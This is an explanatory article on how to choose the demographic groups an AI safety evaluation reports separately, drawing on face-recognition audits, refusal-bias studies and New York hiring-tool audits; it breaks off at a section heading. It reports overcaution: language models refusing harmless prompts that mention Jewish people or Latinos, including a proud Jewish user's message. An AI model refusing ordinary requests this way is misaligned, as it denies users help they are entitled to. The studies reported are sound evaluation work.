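# Choosing which groups an AI safety evaluation reports separately

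## What it means to report a safety evaluation by group

A disaggregated evaluation tests an AI system and reports the results separately for different groups of people. In a safety evaluation, the system receives a set of test cases, such as questions for a chatbot or photographs for a face-recognition program, and a person or another program judges each response. The system's failure rate is the share of cases in which it behaves unsafely or refuses when it should help. Evaluators usually publish one failure rate for the whole test set. In a disaggregated evaluation, they also publish one for each group, such as women and men or different age bands.

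The case for reporting results by group is mostly arithmetic. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. A test set holds 100 cases, 90 from people in group A and 10 from people in group B. The system gets every group A case right and every group B case wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though its accuracy for group B is 0%.

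An overall score is an average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the test cases. In this example, that is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A group with a smaller share has less effect on the total. If group B had supplied 1% of the cases, the system could have failed all of them and still scored 99%. The weights also reflect who is in the test set, not who will use the system, so a group that is common among users can still barely affect the score if the test's builders collected few cases from it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) raises the same problem with leaderboards, which are public rankings of language models by a single overall score.

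### Gender Shades

Researchers had been splitting face-recognition results by lighting, pose, race, gender and age since the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the practice widely known. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as "male" or "female".

The existing photo collections were of little use for comparing groups because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, and darker-skinned women were under 8% of either. "Gender Shades" instead used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the paper counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The table gives the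 percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
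| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Splitting the results by one trait at a time can reveal a gap but attribute it to too broad a group. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as its rate for lighter-skinned men. Its combined error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned faces wrongly suggests that it works badly for darker-skinned people in general. Across the three products, darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A group defined by two or more traits at once, like this one, is called an intersectional group. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that the experiences of Black women differ from those of women overall or Black people overall.

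Picture quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which include both lighter- and darker-skinned people and match the European ones in resolution. The products again did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 23.8% to 36.0%, so picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Skin tone is not necessarily the cause, because, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, facial geometry or styles of presenting gender could also contribute if they are rare in the products' training data.

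Misclassifying a face is less serious than the failures most safety evaluations test for, but the same arithmetic applies. The study also prompted all three companies to release new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that these versions' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

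Developers have not made reporting by group routine since then. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, using a scale from 0 (nothing reported) through 1 (a vague mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). On differences in performance between groups, models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.82, and no earlier quarter averaged above 1.5. Outside evaluators covered the subject more fully. The scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the underlying tests. In the accompanying interviews, one employee of a commercial developer said that bias was "not a priority right now".

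### Where the groups come from

The results of a safety evaluation can be split by any set of groups, demographic or otherwise, so an evaluator who wants to report by group has to choose which ones to use. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies and found that the practitioners struggled with parts of the assessment, including identifying the relevant groups. In practice, candidate groups come from the law, from the people being grouped, or from an algorithm.

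Anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as race, sex and age, and a group defined by one of those traits is called a protected class. An evaluator can use the law's list to choose which groups to report separately. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule in medicine, requiring separate clinical-trial results by race, gender and age. The main appeal of a legal list is that the evaluator did not write it, and so cannot quietly leave off a group whose results would embarrass the developer. There is also a moral reason to use it, because many of these groups are already disadvantaged, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a system that serves them badly may compound existing injustices.

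Self-identified categories are labels that people choose for themselves. In *Gender Shades*, by contrast, annotators assigned each politician's gender from names, titles and appearance. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with consent and payment, and asked the people pictured to state their own pronouns, ancestry and age. This avoids guessing people's race or gender from a picture. Such guesses can entrench stereotypes and, when wrong, hurt the person.

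The evaluator needs to know who belongs to which group, whether the labels come from the law or from the people themselves. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes this as an operational gap, since an institution that wants to monitor protected groups must first solve a demographic data problem. An algorithmic search can begin without such labels.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, tested an automated auditor on the *Gender Shades* portraits of politicians. They first trained a gender classifier on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. On the portraits, it misclassified 39.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. They then trained the auditor, a second program, to predict the classifier's errors from a compressed version of each image, without giving it any information about race or skin tone. After the first round,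 the three portraits with the highest predicted error all showed women. The researchers used the auditor's output to correct the classifier and ran the audit again, and the top portraits then all showed dark-skinned women.

The second result is more impressive because the correct answers that the auditor learned from were themselves genders. It is still a small demonstration. The auditor produced scores rather than group names, and the researchers identified the groups by looking at a handful of photographs, already knowing what to expect. Searching is appealing because it could find a group nobody would have thought to list. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) observe in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that there are exponentially many ways to divide a population, and that an evaluator cannot always tell beforehand which few of them matter.

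### How to read a group's result

A failure rate measured on a test set is an estimate, and a different set of test cases would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that covers the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. A failure rate of 12% with an interval from 10% to 14% supports a much firmer statement than 12% with an interval from 2% to 35%. The fewer cases a group has, the wider its interval tends to be. An evaluator who compares two groups' failure rates without their intervals may mistake chance variation for a real difference.

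The "true value" also needs a definition. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the larger set of similar questions. Intervals for the larger set are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the larger set. Anyone who says that a chatbot is less safe for older users is almost always making a claim about the larger set, and needs the wider interval.

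Some systems return a probability instead of a verdict. A content filter, for example, might give a message an 80% chance of being a threat. The filter is calibrated if about 80% of the messages given that score are threats, and likewise for every other score. Like accuracy, calibration averaged over all messages can hide errors within groups. Suppose that four-fifths of the messages given 80% come from group A, where 90% of them are threats, and one-fifth come from group B, where 40% are. The filter is calibrated overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%), but it gives these group B messages an 80% chance of being threats when most are harmless. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups.

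The evaluator's aim also matters. In a confirmatory evaluation, the evaluator names the suspected difference in advance and designs the test to settle whether it exists. In an exploratory evaluation, the evaluator looks for differences that might deserve a proper test later. Barocas and colleagues hold that confirmatory work has to account for every other factor that could affect the result, and they give an example of how easily one can be missed. In 2019 NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often when that person was Asian than when the person was Black or white. NIST notes in its report that the gap might arise because the time between the two photographs differed between the groups.

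By that standard, most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory. *Gender Shades* arguably is too. Its use of official portraits kept pose and lighting fairly constant, but the study did not control for age, glasses, hairstyle or facial expression. This limits what the results establish about causes, though it does not make them wrong, and gaps of 20 or 30 percentage points are hard to dismiss. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), which examines how shortcuts in testing alter the measured bias of vision-language models, labels its breakdown by demographic group "descriptive and exploratory" because the groups overlap.

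### What each added group costs

Splitting results once can expose a hidden failure, and there is some support for splitting them further. When Xiang and colleagues ran common computer-vision models on their images, they found the largest gaps between groups that combined several traits. However, small groups also tend to have the most extreme figures by chance.

Every split leaves fewer cases in each group. The Sony collection divides into 1,234 groups by age band, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with between 1 and 1,129 images per group and a median of 9. Since the main participants contributed about six images each, a typical group may contain only one or two people. Shrinking the test set to save resources makes this worse. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, halving the test set left some demographic groups with no cases.

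More groups also mean more comparisons, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator uses a statistical test that wrongly finds a difference one time in twenty. Over a hundred comparisons between groups that the system treats alike, the test will find about five differences, and the evaluator can't tell from the output that they are spurious. If any set of people can count as a group, an evaluator can always find a difference in an imperfect system. Kearns and colleagues note that such a system is "unfair" to the group made up of exactly those people it got wrong. Knowing this doesn't help an evaluator predict how the system will treat the next user, so evaluators have to restrict what counts as a group.

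Xiang and colleagues addressed both problems when they looked for the best- and worst-served groups. They compared only groups with at least ten people, and they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but real differences harder to detect. A model could also have failed everyone in the groups with fewer than ten people without affecting the comparison.

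## Working from the harm to the groups it could fall on

To choose groups, an evaluator first names the harm that the evaluation tests for, then asks who might suffer it and which of their traits could change how the system behaves. For example, testing a chatbot for dangerous advice about self-harm calls for results by age, while testing it for hateful text about a religion calls for results by religion.

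*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same order of work for language models that answer surveys in place of people. It says researchers should derive the groups from the decision at stake and fix them before looking at any results. Its example is an electricity tariff that encourages people to charge their cars at certain hours. The most informative split is probably between households with and without a private charging point, which no standard list of demographic groups contains.

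### Four roles a group can play

A group can matter to a safety test in four ways. Its members may use the system, be the subject of its output, write in a particular language or dialect, or be the raters who judge whether the output is safe. The table gives examples of groups in each role for two harms.

| Role | Advice about self-harm | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|
| User | Teenagers and adults | People writing about their own religion or ethnicity, and outsiders writing about it |
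| Person the output is about | A child, partner or patient the user is worried about | The religions, nationalities and other groups that a request attacks |
| Language or dialect of the prompt | Languages with little safety training data | Dialects with an everyday word that outsiders take for a slur |
| Rater | Clinicians, and people who have harmed themselves | Members of the attacked group, and everyone else |

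Each role needs a different test. To compare users, the evaluator repeats a request but changes the information the system has about the sender. To compare the people an output is about, the evaluator changes the group named in the request. To compare languages, the evaluator translates or rephrases the request. To compare raters, the evaluator shows the same response to different people, so the system's behaviour stays the same and only the measured failure rate can change.

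### Hateful requests about different groups

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) measures how refusal rates change with the group under attack. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 hostile requests from an existing collection, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare. They rewrote each request to target each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, which made 32,800 requests. They sent these to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last under two safety settings. A safe model would refuse every request, so a lower refusal rate for one group means weaker protection for that group. Khorramrouz and Levy call this difference in refusal rates selective refusal bias.

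All the models refused requests attacking some groups more often than requests attacking others. Among religions, they refused most often for Jewish and Muslim people and least often for Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three most protected nationalities, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least protected. Requests attacking transgender people drew more refusals than requests attacking men or women, except in GPT-4o, where gender made no statistically significant difference. Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combined groups on half of the requests. When they combined two heavily protected groups, as in "Mexican transgender men", the refusal rate was usually between the rates for the two groups separately.

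The refusal rates are more trustworthy than the rest of the results. Khorramrouz and Levy sorted responses into refusals, full compliance and compliance with a disclaimer, first by keyword and then by asking the tested model to classify its own responses. Compared with human labels, this sorting had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of about 98% on refusals but only about 55% on each of the other two categories. They also ran each request only once.

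Their choice of groups limited what they could find. For nationality, they chose the three most populous countries in each of seven regions. Population is a fair guide to how many people a failure could affect, but a small nationality that attracts a lot of abuse could not appear in the results.

The groups with the least protection included men, Americans and Christians, whom most lists of disadvantaged groups would leave out. A hateful article about Americans may do less damage than one about Mexicans, which would make the uneven protection less troubling. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure the severity of the harm, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

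### Harmless messages that mention a group

A model might refuse more hateful requests about Jewish people because it is better at recognising antisemitism, or because the word "Jewish" makes it refuse more of everything. Testing only hostile requests cannot show which explanation is right. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on both hostile and harmless prompts. Their main evidence on groups comes from ToxiGen, which has about 251,000 prompts, half of them hostile, covering 13 groups. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also judged the responses.

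Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user wrote about loving their people and being proud to be Jewish, the closely related Llama-3-8B refused to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. A safeguard meant to protect Jewish people from hateful text had kept a Jewish user from getting an answer. Some of the extra protection that Khorramrouz and Levy measured may therefore be a reaction to identity words. This explanation is likely but not certain, because they tested a much larger version of Llama 3.1.

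An evaluator needs separate rates of wrongful refusal and harmful compliance for every group, because a failure rate that adds the two together would hide this pattern. On one benchmark, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across models (−0.03). Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% of that benchmark's harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

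Comparing groups by their overall refusal rates can also mislead when the groups have different mixes of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80% of hostile prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whatever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are hostile, the model refuses 52% of that group's prompts (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%). If 40% are hostile for another group, it refuses 38%, and the 14-point gap comes only from the test set's mix of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's rate would be if all groups had the same mix. For Llama-3-8B on ToxiGen, the correction was at most 1.16 percentage points.

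Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people much less well than racial and religious groups, but this is clear in their figures for only one model, Airavata. It complied with 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.05% of these prompts, its lowest rate for any of the 13 groups.

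The judges disagreed too much for small differences in harmful compliance to be meaningful. One put Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The first judge's rates for individual groups ranged only from 0.04% to 0.20% for that model. The two judges agreed closely on refusals, so the finding about harmless prompts is much more reliable.

### Responses to different users

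*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study, examined whether ChatGPT responds differently to different users. Names are a rough signal of identity and the chatbot can take them into account, so the researchers used them to compare responses across two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Black, Asian, Hispanic and white). A language model checked the responses for harmful stereotypes, and human raters' judgements supported its ratings. The study covered six models and 66 tasks across millions of interactions, and found that reinforcement learning late in training significantly reduced the biases.

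OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that some users never share a name and that other information about them probably affects the responses too. The study also focused on English conversations and common American names. Its groups suit a test for gender or racial stereotypes, but they would be little use for testing self-harm advice to teenagers, because none is defined by age.

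Two later company evaluations of bias compared political viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing positions with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. OpenAI also built an automated test of political bias and, according to Fox News, found significantly less bias in two GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Neither test can replace the names study, because a chatbot could be fair to both sides of an argument and still give worse answers to users with certain names.

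### What developers publish

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they release alongside a model. The 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are organized more by type of harm than by group of people. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic divides the chapter on safeguards into harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity. Child safety is the only heading there that names a demographic group, and it could cover both children who use the system and children the output is about. The bias section includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and health.

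This arrangement makes it easier to see which harm has become more common than to see who suffers it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responds to users discussing suicide and self-harm. A parent or a school would want to know whether the regressions were worse for teenagers. Google sometimes spreads the information over several documents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation.

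Reuel and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their survey of developers' reports on models released up to the third quarter of 2025. On the survey's scale from 0 to 3, Google's reports averaged 1.33 for differences in performance between groups, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67. All three companies scored higher on sensitive content such as hate speech (2.0, 1.29 and 1.33). Interviewees linked the attention to sensitive content with companies' fear for their reputations. One employee of a commercial developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required.

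Across all the social impacts in the survey, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap is probably because Reuel and colleagues found outside work by searching for evaluations of these impacts, but included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned the impacts.

### How product teams choose

The best evidence on how developers pick groups comes from Madaio and colleagues, who interviewed a manager from each of ten teams and then ran workshops in which the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation. Seven teams, working on products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection, completed the workshops. Every team named more affected people than a single evaluation could cover, so they had to rank them, and this caused more debate than any other part of the workshops.

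Several participants wanted to start with the groups that would suffer the most serious harm. Most teams couldn't measure this because they rarely spoke to the people affected, so they guessed. Three of the seven teams considered how easily they could fix a problem. One participant's example of a quick fix was British English, although its speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results and are hardly marginalised. Participants also asked which failures might go viral or make headlines, which favours groups that can attract publicity.

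Commercial priorities also affected the choice. Almost every team said that its company released products in some markets before others, mostly according to the business opportunity. The fraud-detection team had to balance the interests of the money-transfer companies that bought its system, the government's fraud auditors, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block. It consulted the companies and the auditors. A manager on the team said that the customer, in this case the money-transfer company, "defines what is the best metric".

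The workshops took place before ChatGPT's release and recorded what teams planned to do, which may differ from what they later did. Still, none of the teams discussed the subject in the two to six weeks between the two workshop sessions, so it was probably not a pressing concern.

### Criteria for a shortlist

An evaluator can do better than these teams by writing down the criteria before ranking the groups. One obvious criterion is severity, meaning how badly one failure could hurt a member of the group. Severity depends on the harm as much as on the group. For example, bad advice about self-harm could kill a teenager in crisis, while a poor text prediction would only annoy someone writing in British English.

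There should also be a plausible reason why the system would treat the group differently. Kutzner and colleagues point to gaps in training data, which tends to cover older people, people on low incomes and speakers of less common languages poorly. Sometimes a test can narrow down the cause. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of five speech-recognition systems that made many more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Both groups read the same words, so the errors probably came from differences in pronunciation rather than vocabulary. That result would justify reporting by accent or dialect as well as by race.

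An evaluator has reason to include a disadvantaged group even when it is unclear how the harm would reach them, because a failure may add to other injustices. The evaluator should also estimate how many people are exposed to the harm. For hateful text, that number includes people who have never used the system. Finally, someone must be able to act on the result. The developer might retrain the model, a school might restrict its use, or users might choose another product.

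These criteria often conflict. One workshop participant suggested multiplying the harm to a group by its share of users. Suppose a system fails a group of one million users 0.1 percentage points more often than everyone else, and a group of 10,000 users 2 points more often. If each person uses the system once, the larger group suffers 1,000 extra failures and the smaller group 200. The smaller group ranks first only if each of its failures is more than five times as harmful as one in the larger group. The ranking depends on a severity weight that the evaluator has probably guessed. Madaio and colleagues warn that such calculations tend to favour large groups over smaller, more marginalised ones.

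The group whose shared trait causes a failure may differ from the group that the failure disadvantages. Barocas and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that struggles with certain hairstyles more common among one gender. An engineer needs the results by hairstyle to find the cause. Results by gender make the cause harder to find, but they show who bears the burden, and Barocas and colleagues consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender in that sense. An evaluator with enough resources should report both sets of results.

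Choosing groups by whether anyone can act on the result can easily become a preference for simple fixes, as the British English example shows. This criterion works better as a final check than as a way to rank groups, and it should count responses other than a technical fix, such as delaying a release or warning users. Severity and mechanism are the best criteria to apply first, because together they keep the list short and relevant to the harm. Considering disadvantage can then bring back groups that were left out only because nobody had studied them. The number of people exposed is most useful for choosing between groups that face similar harm.

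### Who should have a say

No single organisation has all the information that these criteria require. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is possible to specify the process each party should follow, even though nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses. It considers the obligations of providers and deployers separately. This separation makes sense for choosing groups, because a provider can test whether refusals vary with the group named in a request, while a school that deploys the chatbot knows its pupils' ages and home languages.

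Some participants in the workshops wanted their company to issue a general list of groups, which each team would adapt to its product. One proposed that a team should at least have to consider and prioritise every group on the list. This rule would make it harder for a team to drop a group quietly, as long as the team also published its reasons. It would not by itself involve the people affected. Participants wanted to hear from experts and from people with experience of the harms, but their teams usually consulted only customers and users, often after building the product.

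People may also object to an evaluation of their group. Barocas and colleagues note that a dataset recording who belongs to a group can itself cause harm, which raises the question of who decides whether to run the evaluation. This question matters less when testing for hateful text, because an evaluator can change the group named in a request without collecting information about any real person. Measuring how a system treats its actual users by religion or sexual orientation requires a record of those traits, so those users have a much stronger claim to be asked first, even where the law calls for the comparison.

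## Groups fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, fixes the groups that auditors of hiring software must compare. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that screens job applicants with such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish how it treats applicants of different sexes and races. A hiring tool is very different from a chatbot, but New York's published audits give unusually good evidence of how a legally fixed list of groups works in practice.

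### The groups New York requires

The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York requires separate results for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which US companies with at least 100 employees report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law. The city's example has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, which make 14 combinations.

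For each category, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. The table gives the city's example for race and ethnicity.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
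| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84. When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scored above the median for all applicants. This measure works poorly for a tool whose users interview only the top tenth, because two groups can have equal shares above the median and very unequal shares in that top tenth.

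An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must then explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. In the city's example, the exclusion could remove three of the 14 combinations, including a group of 17 people that has the only ratio below 0.8.

A percentage is a strange way to decide which groups are too small. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, and groups of four people are kept because four is 2.4% of 168. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is easily enough people for a useful estimate.

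The auditor must also state how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown. In the example there are 250 of them.

### The four-fifths rule

Most readers of these audits compare the impact ratio with 0.8. The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact means that the selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

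The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.75 does not prove that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on workplace discrimination, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

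Local Law 144 doesn't use the threshold. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that the law doesn't require any specific action, whatever the audit results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break another.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city had no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to their tools, so a missing audit doesn't show that a company broke the law.

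In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because an audit can contain 23 ratios, some of them for tiny groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets had no clear pattern.

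Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. By the city's definition, an impact ratio can't be more than 1, since no category can have a higher selection rate than the most selected one. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had left out some groups when choosing the comparison group.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some of the test data was worthless for measuring bias. One audit gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

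Even when an audit used real records, readers often couldn't tell whose they were. The city lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using it for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no records from its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues suspect that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue include the same underlying results. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

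### How missing answers change the result

Missing demographic data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change each impact ratio. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, that the tool selected *s* of them, and that *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

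*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the demographic group of another 250 applicants is unknown. The selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6%, if all 250 were Black and none were selected, or as high as 420 ÷ 640 = 65.6%, if all 250 were Black and all were selected. The impact ratio, published as 0.84, could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

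Across the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under this assumption, about 38 of the 250 unknown applicants in the city's example would be Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, so the apparent pass could still be a failure.

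These ranges include every result the data can't rule out, even unlikely ones. Auditors could easily narrow them, because they know which of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it had selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 of them could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of unknown applicants for this reason. New York doesn't require this, and it bars auditors from guessing people's race or sex to fill the gaps.

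### Pooling results from different jobs

An audit with complete data can still hide a problem if it combines many jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games that the vendor pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Pymetrics' models then recommended some of the applicants to the employers. The company tries to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had previously found no group differences large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

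The pooled figures were consistent with that finding. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5% ÷ 58.3% = 0.90, well above 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this measure, 10.6% of the positions they could test had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% had it against Asian applicants. Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and Asian applicants sent 14.7%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group for those positions, about 40,800 more applications would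 have gone forward.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when an auditor pools them. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Bana's example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
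|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Bana told Dunham that this was "roughly the pattern we found", but dilution probably mattered more than cancellation. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few large gaps in the other direction to cancel out. Averaging can hide a large gap at one position in ten when the other nine have small gaps.

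Pooling can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 80% of men and 60% of women for a job that is easy to get, and 40% of men and 30% of women for a competitive one. The impact ratio for women is 0.75 for both jobs. But if 80% of the women apply for the easy job and 80% of the men apply for the competitive one, the pooled audit would show women ahead, with 54% of women and 48% of men selected. Comparing groups by their overall refusal rates is misleading in the same way when one group's prompts are more hostile than another's.

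Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and point out that New York's example appears to pool all the data. The city doesn't require employers whose data are pooled to have hired for the same type of job. But testing positions separately leaves less data for each one. The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, because too few people had reported their race at the others. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't tell whether any employer broke the law.

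### The federal retreat from disparate impact

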